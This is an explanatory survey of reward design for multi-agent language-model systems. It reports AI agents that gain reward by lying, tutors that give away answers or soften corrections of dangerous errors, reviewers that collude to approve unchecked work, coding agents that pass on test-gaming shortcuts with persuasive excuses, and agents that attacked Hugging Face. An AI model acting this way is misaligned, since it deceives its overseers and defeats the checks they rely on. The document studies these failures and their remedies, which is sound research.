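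A similar term could separate Blue's two reports in Among Us if the designer chose the right facts. Red may really have left the room containing the body, so the program would also have to check whether Blue was there to see it, or it would miss the lie. Suppose Blue's invented report raises each of the three listeners' belief that Blue saw Red leave from 0.2 to 0.8. Their total error on this fact rises by 1.8, so a penalty weight above about 0.58 would outweigh the speaking reward of 1.05. But if the measure adds up errors over many facts, Blue could still offset the lie by telling the crew several true things they didn't know.

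In a game, the program has a complete record of what every player saw, but elsewhere a person or another model usually has to judge what is true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that rewarding true answers gives an agent a reason to report what it believes, and that this incentive can remain even when the evaluator makes random mistakes. But an agent that learns to predict the mistakes may earn more by exploiting them. Wei and colleagues used the same language model as juror and auditor, so a false claim that the model accepted in both roles would raise the prosecutor's belief score and avoid the penalty.

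## Tutors that give away the answer

A message can be true, relevant and immediately useful to the listener, and still defeat the designer's purpose. Suppose a designer trains one language model to tutor another, and rewards the tutor whenever the student gets the right answer. The tutor can earn this reward by stating the answer. The designer wanted the student to learn to reason, but the reward measures only the student's success on the current problem. A reward for moving the student's belief towards the right answer, like the one in Among Us, would also favour stating the answer.

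### A diagnosis revealed too early

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a tutor for hospital ward rounds, where a senior doctor guides a group of trainees through a case. In the paper's simulator, language models play the patient, the students and the tutor. The tutor is supposed to ask questions that lead the students to examine the evidence, discuss their doubts and work out the diagnosis themselves.

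In early experiments, the reward emphasised whether the group eventually reached the correct diagnosis. The tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too early, which He and colleagues call the "spoiler shortcut". The students reached the right diagnosis but did little of the reasoning.

The second failure came from rewarding friendliness and a pleasant tone. The tutor became too agreeable, and when a student made a dangerous medical inference, it sometimes softened or omitted its correction. Contradicting a student can make a conversation less pleasant, so the reward discouraged it even when a patient's safety was at stake. He et al. describe both failures but don't report how often they occurred.

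Their repaired reward has no score for reaching the diagnosis. Instead, a language model and some simple checks score each response in three areas:

- Structure covers the format, the fit with the teaching plan, and whether the tutor asks the group an open question instead of giving an answer.
- Analysis covers how well the tutor's private notes assess each student and the group.
- Clinical quality covers factual accuracy and safety.

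The reward is normally the sum of these scores. But if a response gets a negative score for accuracy, safety or basic format, a veto replaces the sum with −15, so the tutor can't make up for dangerous advice by teaching well. The veto applied to 8 to 12 per cent of responses early in training and to fewer than 2 per cent later. Revealing the diagnosis mainly lowers the score for asking an open question and does not trigger the veto.

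He and colleagues then trained versions with parts of the reward missing. GPT-4.1 rated them from 1 to 10 on unseen cases.

| Training | Teaching strategy | Managing the group | Medical accuracy and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 8.33 | 8.41 | 8.26 |
| Without the veto | 8.30 | 8.39 | 6.92 |
| Without the clinical scores | 8.28 | 8.38 | 7.55 |
| Without the structure scores | 7.95 | 8.32 | 8.20 |
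| Without the analysis scores | 8.12 | 7.45 | 8.22 |
| No reinforcement learning | 7.58 | 7.83 | 7.65 |

Removing the veto lowered the safety rating by 1.34 points and hardly changed the other two. This is good evidence that the veto helped with the second failure. The evidence on the spoiler shortcut is weaker, because the ratings don't show how often the tutor revealed the diagnosis or whether students could diagnose a new case alone. In a separate study, 200 medical students rated the tutor highly, but He and colleagues acknowledge that measuring lasting learning would take longer trials.

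### Which message each reward selects

An example with illustrative numbers shows how the choice of reward matters. A tutor can give a student either a hint or the answer. The student solves 40 per cent of current problems after a hint and 95 per cent after the answer. Later, working alone on new problems, it solves 60 per cent if the tutor gave hints and 30 per cent if the tutor gave answers.

| Reward for the tutor | Hint | Answer | Message selected |
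|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the current problem | 0.40 | 0.95 | Answer |
| The same, minus 0.5 for revealing the answer | 0.40 | 0.45 | Answer |
| The same, minus 0.75 for revealing the answer | 0.40 | 0.20 | Hint |
| Success on later problems | 0.60 | 0.30 | Hint |
| Success on current and later problems, added together | 1.00 | 1.25 | Answer |

A penalty changes the tutor's choice only if it exceeds 0.55, the extra reward for giving the answer on the current problem. If the judge misses some disclosures, the penalty must be larger. With a judge that catches 60 per cent of them, a penalty of 0.75 reduces the tutor's reward by only 0.45 on average, so giving the answer still earns a higher reward than withholding it, 0.50 compared with 0.40.

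Rewarding success on a later test as well as immediate success may not be enough either. In this example, the tutor would prefer the hint only if later success counted more than 1.83 times as much as immediate success.

### Changing the penalty for leakage

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, varied such a penalty in a tutor for mathematics. After each conversation, the simulated student attempted the same problem several times with the whole conversation still in view. The tutor's reward was

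share of correct attempts − λ if any judge rejected the conversation

The judges were language models that checked for answer leakage (the tutor giving away the solution) and unhelpful teaching. The researchers tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems.

| Penalty λ | Increase in the student's solve rate | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
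| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the leakage rate. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage and lowered the gain in solve rate by only 5.3 points. The tutor with a penalty of 1.0 leaked more than the one with 0.75 and helped its students slightly less, so a designer can't assume that a larger penalty always reduces leakage.

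The fall in solve rate may overstate what students lost, since a student can copy an answer that is still in view. But a tutor can also avoid leakage by giving little help. Removing the student's success from a stricter version of the reward cut leakage to 3.4 per cent and the increase in solve rate to 7.6 points.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCO*, object that a reward for correct answers can't distinguish understanding from repetition. Their progress reward depends partly on the probability the student model assigns to a correct response. A second reward favours hints one level less explicit than the level most likely to produce a correct response. Their tutor raised the solve rate by 30.2 points with 12.9 per cent leakage, both slightly better than the results for the tutor with a penalty of 1.25. They describe the reduction in leakage as 14.6 percentage points, but it is 2.2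 points, or 14.6 per cent of the earlier rate.

Removing the reward for choosing the right level of hint raised leakage more (to 20.2 per cent) than removing the progress reward did (to 15.6 per cent). The progress reward has much the same weakness as a reward for correct answers, because stating the answer also makes a correct response more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a teacher model raises the probability of the correct solution by repeating it in the explanation. To prevent this, the paper adds a KL penalty on explanations whose steps would not make sense to the student, given only the question and what it already knows.

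### What counts as leakage

A leakage rate depends heavily on how researchers define and detect leakage. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave tutors the solution to a mathematics problem and told them not to reveal it. A program searched each reply for the digits of the final answer and passed any match to a language model, which decided whether the tutor had given the answer away. On 30 examples, the model's agreement with human annotators was 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The program also recorded when students reached the answer themselves, so that successful tutoring didn't count as leakage.

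The simulated students kept pressing for the answer rather than trying to learn, using either prepared messages or a model trained for the purpose. The last two columns show two defences against the trained student. In the first, the tutor planned its teaching before each reply. In the second, additional models checked each reply and rewrote it if it gave away the answer.

| Tutor model | Prepared messages | Trained student | Trained student, tutor plans first | Trained student, other models check |
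|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 40% | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen-32B | 46% | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen-7B | 75% | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| TutorRL-7B | 75% | 83% | | |

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained TutorRL-7B from the Qwen-7B model in the row above. The training made it withhold the answer for more turns, but it still revealed the answer about as often as Qwen-7B. One likely reason is that the simulated students in its training were not trying to extract the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 withheld answers much more reliably, although its hints sometimes revealed too much.

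Checking only for the final answer fails to catch a tutor that does all the work except the last step. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw this behavior in tutors with low penalties, which asked questions such as "2+3=?". *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) therefore uses a wider definition of leakage, which also includes disclosing a decisive calculation or narrowing the search so much that the learner no longer constructs the key step.

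Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, use similarly strict criteria. Their judge rejects a conversation if the tutor names the key method, even in a question, before the student has attempted anything. They found that TutorRL-7B gave away the solution in 83 per cent of ordinary tutoring conversations, compared with 93 per cent for the model it started from. The 83 per cent rate is far above those that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported for tutors with a penalty, so leakage rates from studies with different criteria are not comparable.

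*Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines giving away the answer narrowly, as stating the final answer. A program blocks any message that does this before the student sees it, so the message can't help the student or earn the tutor a reward. Training raised the students' accuracy from 48.6 to 69.0 per cent. But the program lets worked steps through, and students are tested on the same problem with those steps in view, so a tutor can still do most of the reasoning for them.

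Adding penalties to the blocking lowered the tutor's score on a separate teaching benchmark from 79.2 per cent to 70.6 with a penalty of 0.25 and to 66.0 with 0.5. These penalties also applied to messages that didn't suit a student's preferred teaching style, so the fall can't be attributed to the leakage penalty alone.

### Testing the student on a new problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a delayed test of what students can transfer to other problems would measure learning better. Macina and colleagues built part of this remedy into training. After the conversation, the student attempts a new problem that needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story. The program hides everything the tutor wrote and leaves only the student's own messages. When the student improves, its gain is

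(solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

A student that improves from 28 to 46 per cent, for example, has a gain of 0.18 / 0.72 = 0.25. The tutor's reward is this gain, reduced for excessive length. If a judge finds that the tutor made an error or gave away the solution, the tutor receives −0.2 instead.

The new test did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions. Macina and colleagues trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model and compared some of their replies with human teachers' replies.

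| Training | Gain on new problems | Conversations that handed over the solution | Replies that beat the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the penalty for errors and handing over solutions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With a test on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The simulated student improved about as much whether it worked out the solution or copied it. In the earlier example, the later success rates would be equal instead of 60 and 30 per cent, so the test would no longer favour the hint. A penalty is then necessary, but it can be small because giving the answer no longer earns the tutor anything extra.

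The simulated student's parameters don't change during the conversation, so it carries only its own messages into the test. If it copies a worked solution into them, it can reuse the method on the new problem. The tutor exploited this during development by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. The judge now rejects conversations in which the tutor dictates what the student writes. People may learn less from copying than the simulated student does. Xu and colleagues cite studies raising the concern that AI help can weaken people's later independent performance. A delayed test with real students might therefore favour hints more strongly, but none of these training methods used one.

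A student may also pass a later test with little help from the tutor. Macina and colleagues saw tutors send messages without content and receive a reward for progress the student made unaided. The test also reintroduces the problem of delayed credit, since the tutor may send up to 11 messages before it receives a single reward.

Even this test came too early to reward everything a good tutor does. After training, the largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, although it was not directly rewarded for this. But it stopped assigning independent work altogether. Such work pays off over several problems, but each training episode ended after one.

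## Agents that approve each other's work and pass on shortcuts

When one agent approves another's work, anyone relying on the approval assumes that the reviewer checked the work. But if a designer rewards reviewers for correct verdicts and most of the work is good, a reviewer can earn most of the reward by approving everything. Most of its approvals would be correct, but they wouldn't help anyone tell good work from bad.

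### A rule that the agents cannot satisfy

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this problem using a game for two language-model agents. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) then used the same game in *PROVE* to train a model to behave differently.

In each of ten episodes, the two agents each solve their own task, such as checking a piece of code for bugs. They exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete work log, which records every tool the other agent used and what the tool returned. In the main version of the game, each agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, while a log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000. The complete log never arrives, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

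The agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches the actual quality of the work, and learn whether each verdict was right. Each agent then writes a private note that it can read in later episodes. The game doesn't change the models, so the agents adapt only through what they remember.

The agents follow the rule at first, but Shi and colleagues found that in 93.6 per cent of runs, across ten models, both agents eventually accepted work without the log in the same episode. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although it requires no plan and no intent to deceive. Usually an agent rejects work, learns that it was correct, and writes a note reinterpreting the rule. Of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote such a note before first accepting work without the log.

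Better models did not avoid the problem. On the ten task sequences in Luo and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more of its own tasks than any other model, but the agents in its pairs accepted each other's work without the log in 82 per cent of episodes. The lowest rate was 14 per cent, for Gemma 4 31B.

### Why approval without evidence pays

Suppose that the other agent's work is correct with probability p. A reviewer without the log can expect the following points from its verdict:

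accept: 10p

reject: 10(1 − p)

Accepting earns more points on average whenever p is above ½. The model that Luo and colleagues trained solved about 87 per cent of its tasks, so accepting earned an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earned 1.3. A reviewer that followed the rule would also learn, after 87 per cent of its verdicts, that it had been wrong.

The scoring treats a rejection as a claim that the work is faulty, but under the rule a rejection means only that the reviewer lacks the evidence to accept the work.

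An agent can do better by approving work without checking it, even when the evidence is available, because checking takes effort. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes this as the verifier's dilemma in systems where some parties verify others' computations. If nobody would cheat and checking takes any effort, a verifier does best to report success without checking. But once verifiers stop checking, the others can cheat without being caught. This makes it hard to design rewards that keep both sides honest.

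### How large a penalty would have to be

A designer might keep the outcome-based reward and add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Luo and colleagues calculated how large it would have to be. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one lose 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that turns out to be faulty. Without the log, the expected rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

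Accepting is better if 2p > (1 − p)(2 + λ). To deter it, the penalty therefore has to reach

λ = (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

| Probability that the work is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.87 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

The penalty applies only when the work is faulty, so it has to grow as faults become rarer, without limit as p approaches 1. A penalty that works for today's agents may be too small for better ones, and it may stop working during training if the agents improve. Very large penalties also make training unstable, because a few rare events dominate the learning signal.

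The same arithmetic applies to a model that can guess or admit that it doesn't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models how confident they should be before they answer, and setting the penalty for errors to match. If a right answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, a penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, and a penalty of 9 only above 90 per cent.

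A similar option would help in the verification game. If a reviewer could answer "unverified" and earn 0, it would no longer lose points for admitting that the log was missing. The penalty needed to deter blind acceptance would be (2p − 1) / (1 − p), half what it is without this option. It would be about 5.7 at p = 0.87, but would still grow without limit as p approaches 1.

### A penalty that came too late

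A penalty doesn't have to grow in this way if it applies to every acceptance without the log, whether or not the work is faulty. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tried such a penalty in a shorter version of the game. With a penalty of 10 points, accepting earns 10p − 10 on average, which is negative for any p below 1, while rejecting earns 10(1 − p), which is positive. Agents that understood the new payoffs and wanted points would therefore reject.

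Cahyono introduced the penalty only after a pair had twice accepted each other's work without the log. Cahyono saved the pair's history at that point and restarted from it under different conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted each other's work.

| Change to the game | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
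|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty, not explained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Agents told that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had received no rewards never accepted each other's work without the log, so the reward started the behaviour. The agents' memories then kept it going without the reward. When one agent was replaced with a fresh copy, its partner still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If rewards continued, the new agent often learned to accept unverified work too.

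These results cover only a few episodes after each change, and only pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes. Pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily.

### Paying for evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues replaced the outcome-based training reward with one that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
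| Complete log arrived, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better by 1 point whatever the value of p, so the designer doesn't need to estimate how good the agents are. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than a rejection without evidence, so an agent that rejects everything gives up reward whenever it could have verified the work. A program compares the messages with the original text to decide whether the log arrived, so a reviewer can't earn the reward just by claiming to have seen the log.

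The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with a version of GRPO that compares each verdict with the same verdict in other attempts at the same tasks. Messages received the average reward of the two verdicts, and a private note received the reward of the agent's next verdict. The agents also received separate credit for solving their own tasks. Without it, their task success fell. Throughout training, the agents still saw the old points and were told that their rejections were wrong.

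After 192 training runs of six episodes each, Luo and colleagues tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. The share of individual verdicts that were acceptances without the log fell from 72.5 to 5.5 per cent. The agents still solved 87.0 per cent of their own tasks.

The change did not depend on having a trained partner. When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted work without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, while its partner accepted about as often as before. The change also held when they reworded the rule or changed the length limit on messages. The trained agents still sometimes wrote notes that loosened the rule, but they acted on those notes at the next verdict only 9 per cent of the time, compared with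 72 per cent before training.

### The cost of rejecting correct work

These agents may have learned to reject a lot of good work. The published percentages imply the following totals for the 200 verdicts in the test where the log could not arrive.

| Verdict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 124 | 10 |
| Correct work rejected | 50 | 164 |
| Faulty work accepted | 21 | 1 |
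| Faulty work rejected | 5 | 25 |

Training prevented 20 acceptances of faulty work but led to 114 more rejections of correct work, or 5.7 for each faulty acceptance prevented. If a rejection means discarding the work, this is worthwhile only when accepting faulty work does more than 5.7 times as much harm as rejecting correct work. The agents' score in the game fell from about 6.5 points per verdict to 1.8.

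Cahyono therefore sees accepting a summary as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that nobody can follow. The problem, in Cahyono's view, is that agents keep accepting summaries after the reward has stopped.

But the earlier approvals were of very little use. Before training, 124 of the 145 pieces of work that the reviewers accepted (86 per cent) were correct. Since 87 per cent of all the work was correct, the designer learned nothing more about the quality of a piece from its approval. Rejections after training were equally uninformative about quality but, unlike the approvals, they did not suggest that somebody had checked the work. Approving everything may be the better choice if faults do little harm, but then the designer could skip the review.

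Much of the waste comes from letting reviewers only approve or reject. A reviewer that could also report "unverified" would give the designer a reason to fix the channel without rejecting good work.

### When the log can be sent

Luo and colleagues also tested the agents in a version where they could send the complete log. The trained agents accepted 92.3 per cent of the work whose full log arrived, almost the same as before training (92.0 per cent). They also sent their own logs more often, and acceptances of correct work backed by the full log rose from 40.5 to 50.5 per cent of all verdicts.

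With training, acceptances without the full log fell only from 47.5 to 33.0 per cent of all verdicts. Under a strict comparison, the log was missing or incomplete for 83 of the 200 verdicts after training, and the agents accepted in 66 of those cases. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because 24 of the 66 acceptances followed a complete log in a different format and another 18 followed at least 90 per cent of the log. The other 24, or 12 per cent of all verdicts, were based on weaker evidence.

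In the version of the game where the log could arrive, the agents also became only slightly better at rejecting faulty work. The reported figures imply that they accepted 18 of 26 faulty pieces in that version before training and 15 of 28 afterwards. The full log had arrived in seven of those 15 cases. Over both versions, the share of faulty work they rejected rose from 25.0 to 70.4 per cent, but most of that improvement came from the version where the log couldn't arrive and they rejected nearly everything.

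The reward may partly explain this, because it depends on whether the log arrived, not on whether the reviewer read it. A reviewer that accepts all work with a full log, without reading the log, earns 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74 on average. Careful reading can raise this to at most 1, so the incentive to read is at most 0.26, and it shrinks as the other agent improves. Rewarding evidence removes the incentive to approve work without a log, but the reviewer still faces the verifier's dilemma once the log is there.

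Cahyono got much better results after telling agents that they could now send complete logs. To test them, Cahyono planted faults in one agent's work and counted how often its partner accepted it. Pairs that had been approving each other's work without the log accepted only two of 135 faulty pieces. This suggests that the impossible rule about logs had caused their earlier behaviour and that they could still review properly. The test doesn't show how well they would catch ordinary mistakes, since planted faults may be easier to notice.

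### Shortcuts that spread through a team

In the verification game, the agents learned from feedback on their own verdicts to approve blindly. Agents can also learn from one another how to satisfy a scorer. When OpenAI agents cooperated to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, their main aim seemed to be to understand how their evaluation was scored rather than to steal answer keys, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

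Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested this kind of spread under controlled conditions. They first produced agents that cheated. They had models read synthetic documents about the testing environment, which mentioned known shortcuts and described them as misaligned. They then trained the models on difficult programming problems, with a reward for passing an automated test. A program that passed the test without solving the problem earned the same reward as a real solution. All four models trained this way began to use shortcuts.

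The researchers chose two of them, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B, as sources. They then had the sources work on 163 new problems with 14 other models that had not gone through this training. They counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known shortcut, passed the ordinary test and failed a stricter one. They read 400 of the programs that met this definition and found that all were hacks.

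The sources could influence the other models in three ways. In the first, a model saw several of the source's programs for other problems and was told that they had passed. In the second, both agents worked on a series of problems and recorded their programs and test results in a shared memory. In the third, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language and the other model wrote the program. The table gives hack rates for the Qwen source.

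| Model working with the source | Five example programs | Shared memory | Plan, one attempt | Plan revised after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 28.7% | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 11.1% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 14.0% | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 16.0% | 10.0% | 24.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 40.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

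The last column counts problems on which at least one of up to 16 attempts was a hack, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. With a planner that had not learned to cheat, the rate never exceeded 1.0 per cent. The Gemma source had less influence in most tests. Its programs obviously did something unrelated to the problem, while the Qwen source's shortcut looked like ordinary, reusable supporting code.

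The results suggest that shortcuts can spread between agents by two routes, example code and plans. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied a shortcut from code that had passed but seldom carried one out when a plan called for it. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the Qwen source's shortcut from examples, but it often followed the plan. A designer who tests only one kind of message could therefore miss most of the risk.

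None of these models was rewarded for copying. They saw programs that had passed and tried to write ones that would pass too. They used the shortcuts more often after failing. When Hu and colleagues told models that their first attempt had failed and let them try again, GPT-5.5 produced a hack in 14.5 per cent of such cases after seeing three of the Qwen source's programs, and in 24.9 per cent after seeing ten.

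These rates reflect an artificial worst case more than ordinary teamwork. Sources that had only read the documents or only trained on the programming reward spread hardly any hacks. All the problems were in Python, and the researchers looked for only three kinds of shortcut.

### When a shortcut outlives its source

Hu and colleagues also arranged agents in chains that ran for six steps from a source. Each agent after the source saw the passing programs from the step before. Whether hacks become more common along the chain depends on how easily agents copy them and how often agents can pass without hacking.

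Suppose that a small share x of the programs passed along are hacks, and that each agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees a hack is then about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent that has seen exactly one hack produces a hack itself, and u the probability that an agent that has seen none passes honestly or by some other means. The share of hacks among the next agent's passing programs is approximately

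next share = (kθ / u) × x

Hacks become more common if kθ/u is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. With five examples and θ = 0.1, the factor is 0.63 for an agent that passes 80 per cent of the time without hacks, and 1.67 for one that passes 30 per cent of the time. Better programmers produce more real solutions, which dilute the hacks, although they may also be better at copying a shortcut. In the verification game, by contrast, better work strengthened the incentive to approve without checking.

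When the hacked programs came with comments that justified the shortcut, Hu and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.40 (95 per cent interval 1.44 to 6.34) for Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems that it solved at most half the time. Without such comments, the factor was below 1.

These comments became more common and more persuasive along the Gemini chains. Nobody rewarded the agents for persuading each other, but they were more likely to copy a hack with a convincing excuse, so such excuses were more likely to reach later agents. After six steps, the hacks spread much more easily than the original ones. Qwen3-235B produced hacks in 66.9 per cent of its programs after seeing five from the end of a Gemini chain, compared with 12.1 per cent after seeing five from the Gemma source that started the chain.

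The researchers reversed the growth of hacks by adding real solutions to the programs passed along the chain. They predicted that hacks would start to die out once real solutions made up about 53 per cent of the candidates, and in their tests hacks declined at about that level.

### Choosing the agent that cheats

A team can also favour a cheating agent without copying it. Hu and colleagues had a language model orchestrator assign each new problem to one of four coders. One was a source agent, and the other three had not learned to cheat. The orchestrator's instructions were to get problems solved correctly at a low cost. It saw each coder's earlier programs and how often they had passed the ordinary test.

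Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than an otherwise identical one that did not cheat. Some still did so when the researchers removed all information about cost and model size. Passing the test was a proxy for solving the problem, and the cheating coder was good at passing. The orchestrators therefore repeated the fault in the original reward, although nobody was training them. They could have noticed the shortcuts in the earlier programs. Where agents share their work, giving the cheating coder more problems would also expose the other agents to more of its code.

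The same proxy affected how teams combined their work. In another experiment, the source and three honest coders each wrote a program, and another model wrote the final version using all four programs and their test results. When only the source's program had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack in 23.1 per cent of cases with the Qwen source and 42.7 per cent with the Gemma source. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 34.5 and 12.8 per cent. Most other models rarely submitted a hack. When at least one honest program had also passed, the rate was below 1 per cent for every model.

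### What code review can stop

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review on teams in which the Qwen source wrote the plans. In self-review, the coder had to check whether its program really solved the problem and rewrite it if not. This reduced hacks for every coder, but most coders still produced some.

Separate reviewers did better and blocked most hacks. When the researchers sent the reviewers' objections back to the team, the final programs contained fewer hacks with every reviewer tested, and none or almost none with several of them. But most reviewers approved more hacks when told that the program had passed the ordinary test. Like the agents in the verification game, they gave weight to a favourable outcome when their task was to examine the work.

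A reviewer can stop hacks from spreading without catching every one. Review multiplies the growth factor by the acceptance rate for hacks divided by the acceptance rate for other passing programs. To bring a factor of 3.40 below 1, the reviewer has to accept hacks less than 29 per cent as often as other passing programs. If it accepts 90 per cent of the others, it can accept up to about 26 per cent of the hacks. This assumes that hacks are still rare and that review doesn't change how the agents write their programs.

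Stricter reviewers also reject more good work. Even the reviewers that let through almost no hacks rejected some real solutions. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) measured this effect on ordinary programs. Six language-model reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6 per cent of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0 per cent under the fullest prompt, which asked for more than a verdict. They accepted about 1 per cent of faulty programs in both cases, so the extra work didn't make them noticeably better at finding faults.

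Hu and colleagues recommend treating code, plans and memories from other agents as untrusted. They also advise checking the final program with a test that doesn't share the weaknesses of the one used for the reward.

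## Paying for information that can be checked

Luo and colleagues could reward reviewers for evidence because a program could check whether a work log had arrived. A designer can treat ordinary messages the same way, by checking each stated fact and rewarding it according to how much it should help a teammate find the right answer. This requires a way of scoring beliefs that doesn't reward exaggeration, which statisticians developed long before language models existed.

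### Why a logarithmic score rewards honesty

A scoring rule grades a forecast by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast lowers their expected score. Some authors instead treat the score as a penalty to minimise, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, but the principle is the same.

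The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a collector believes there is a 70 per cent chance that the prize is on the left, and reports a probability of q. Its expected score in bits is

0.7 log₂ q + 0.3 log₂ (1 − q)

The slope of this formula is proportional to 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below 0.7 and negative when q is above 0.7, so the honest report, q = 0.7, earns the most. For any belief p, the expected loss from reporting q instead is the KL divergence between p and q.

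| Reported probability | Expected logarithmic score | Expected score if the rule pays the probability itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.88 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −1.10 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | Minus infinity | 0.70 |

The last column shows why a reward proportional to probability, like the speaking reward in Among Us, encourages exaggeration. A drawback of the logarithmic rule is its unlimited penalty for anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens.

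### Peer prediction

A scoring rule needs an outcome to compare with the forecast, and sometimes nobody can observe one. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed comparing each report with another person's report instead, a method they called peer prediction.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Raters have a good experience with a good product 85 per cent of the time and with a bad one 45 per cent of the time. A rater who has a bad experience should still expect a 54 per cent chance that the next rater will have a good one. If the system paid raters only for agreeing with each other, this rater would do best to falsely report a good experience.

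Peer prediction removes this incentive by turning each report into a forecast. The rater reports only the experience, and a program calculates the chance that the next rater will give a good report, which is 0.54 after a bad report and 0.71 after a good one. The program then scores this forecast with the logarithmic rule. With natural logarithms, a rater who had a bad experience can expect a score of −0.69 for reporting it and −0.75 for claiming a good one. A rater therefore does best by reporting honestly when the other raters are honest.

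It isn't the only equilibrium, however. The same numbers give the following average scores when all raters use the same strategy.

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report honestly | −0.63 |
| Always report a good experience | −0.34 |
| Always report a bad experience | −0.77 |

No rater can earn more by being the only one to abandon any of these strategies, and the one that pays the most reveals nothing about the product. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) confirm in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that truth-telling is typically not the highest-paying equilibrium.

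*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. The workers quickly coordinated on an equilibrium of untruthful reports that paid more than truthful ones. Peer prediction produced less truthful reports than asking people to introspect.

Agents may also drift towards uninformative reports without planning to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies raters who see fine differences in quality but can report only "high" or "low", and who are rewarded for agreeing. Under fairly general conditions, the equilibria in which everybody gives the same report are stable, but at least one informative equilibrium is unstable. A small departure from this informative equilibrium can therefore grow until the reports carry no information.

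Collusion also doesn't need to include every agent. In an example from *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), 40 of 100 agents agree to always report the same signal. A colluder earns 0.92 from each comparison with another colluder and −0.28 from each comparison with an honest agent who reports the other signal.

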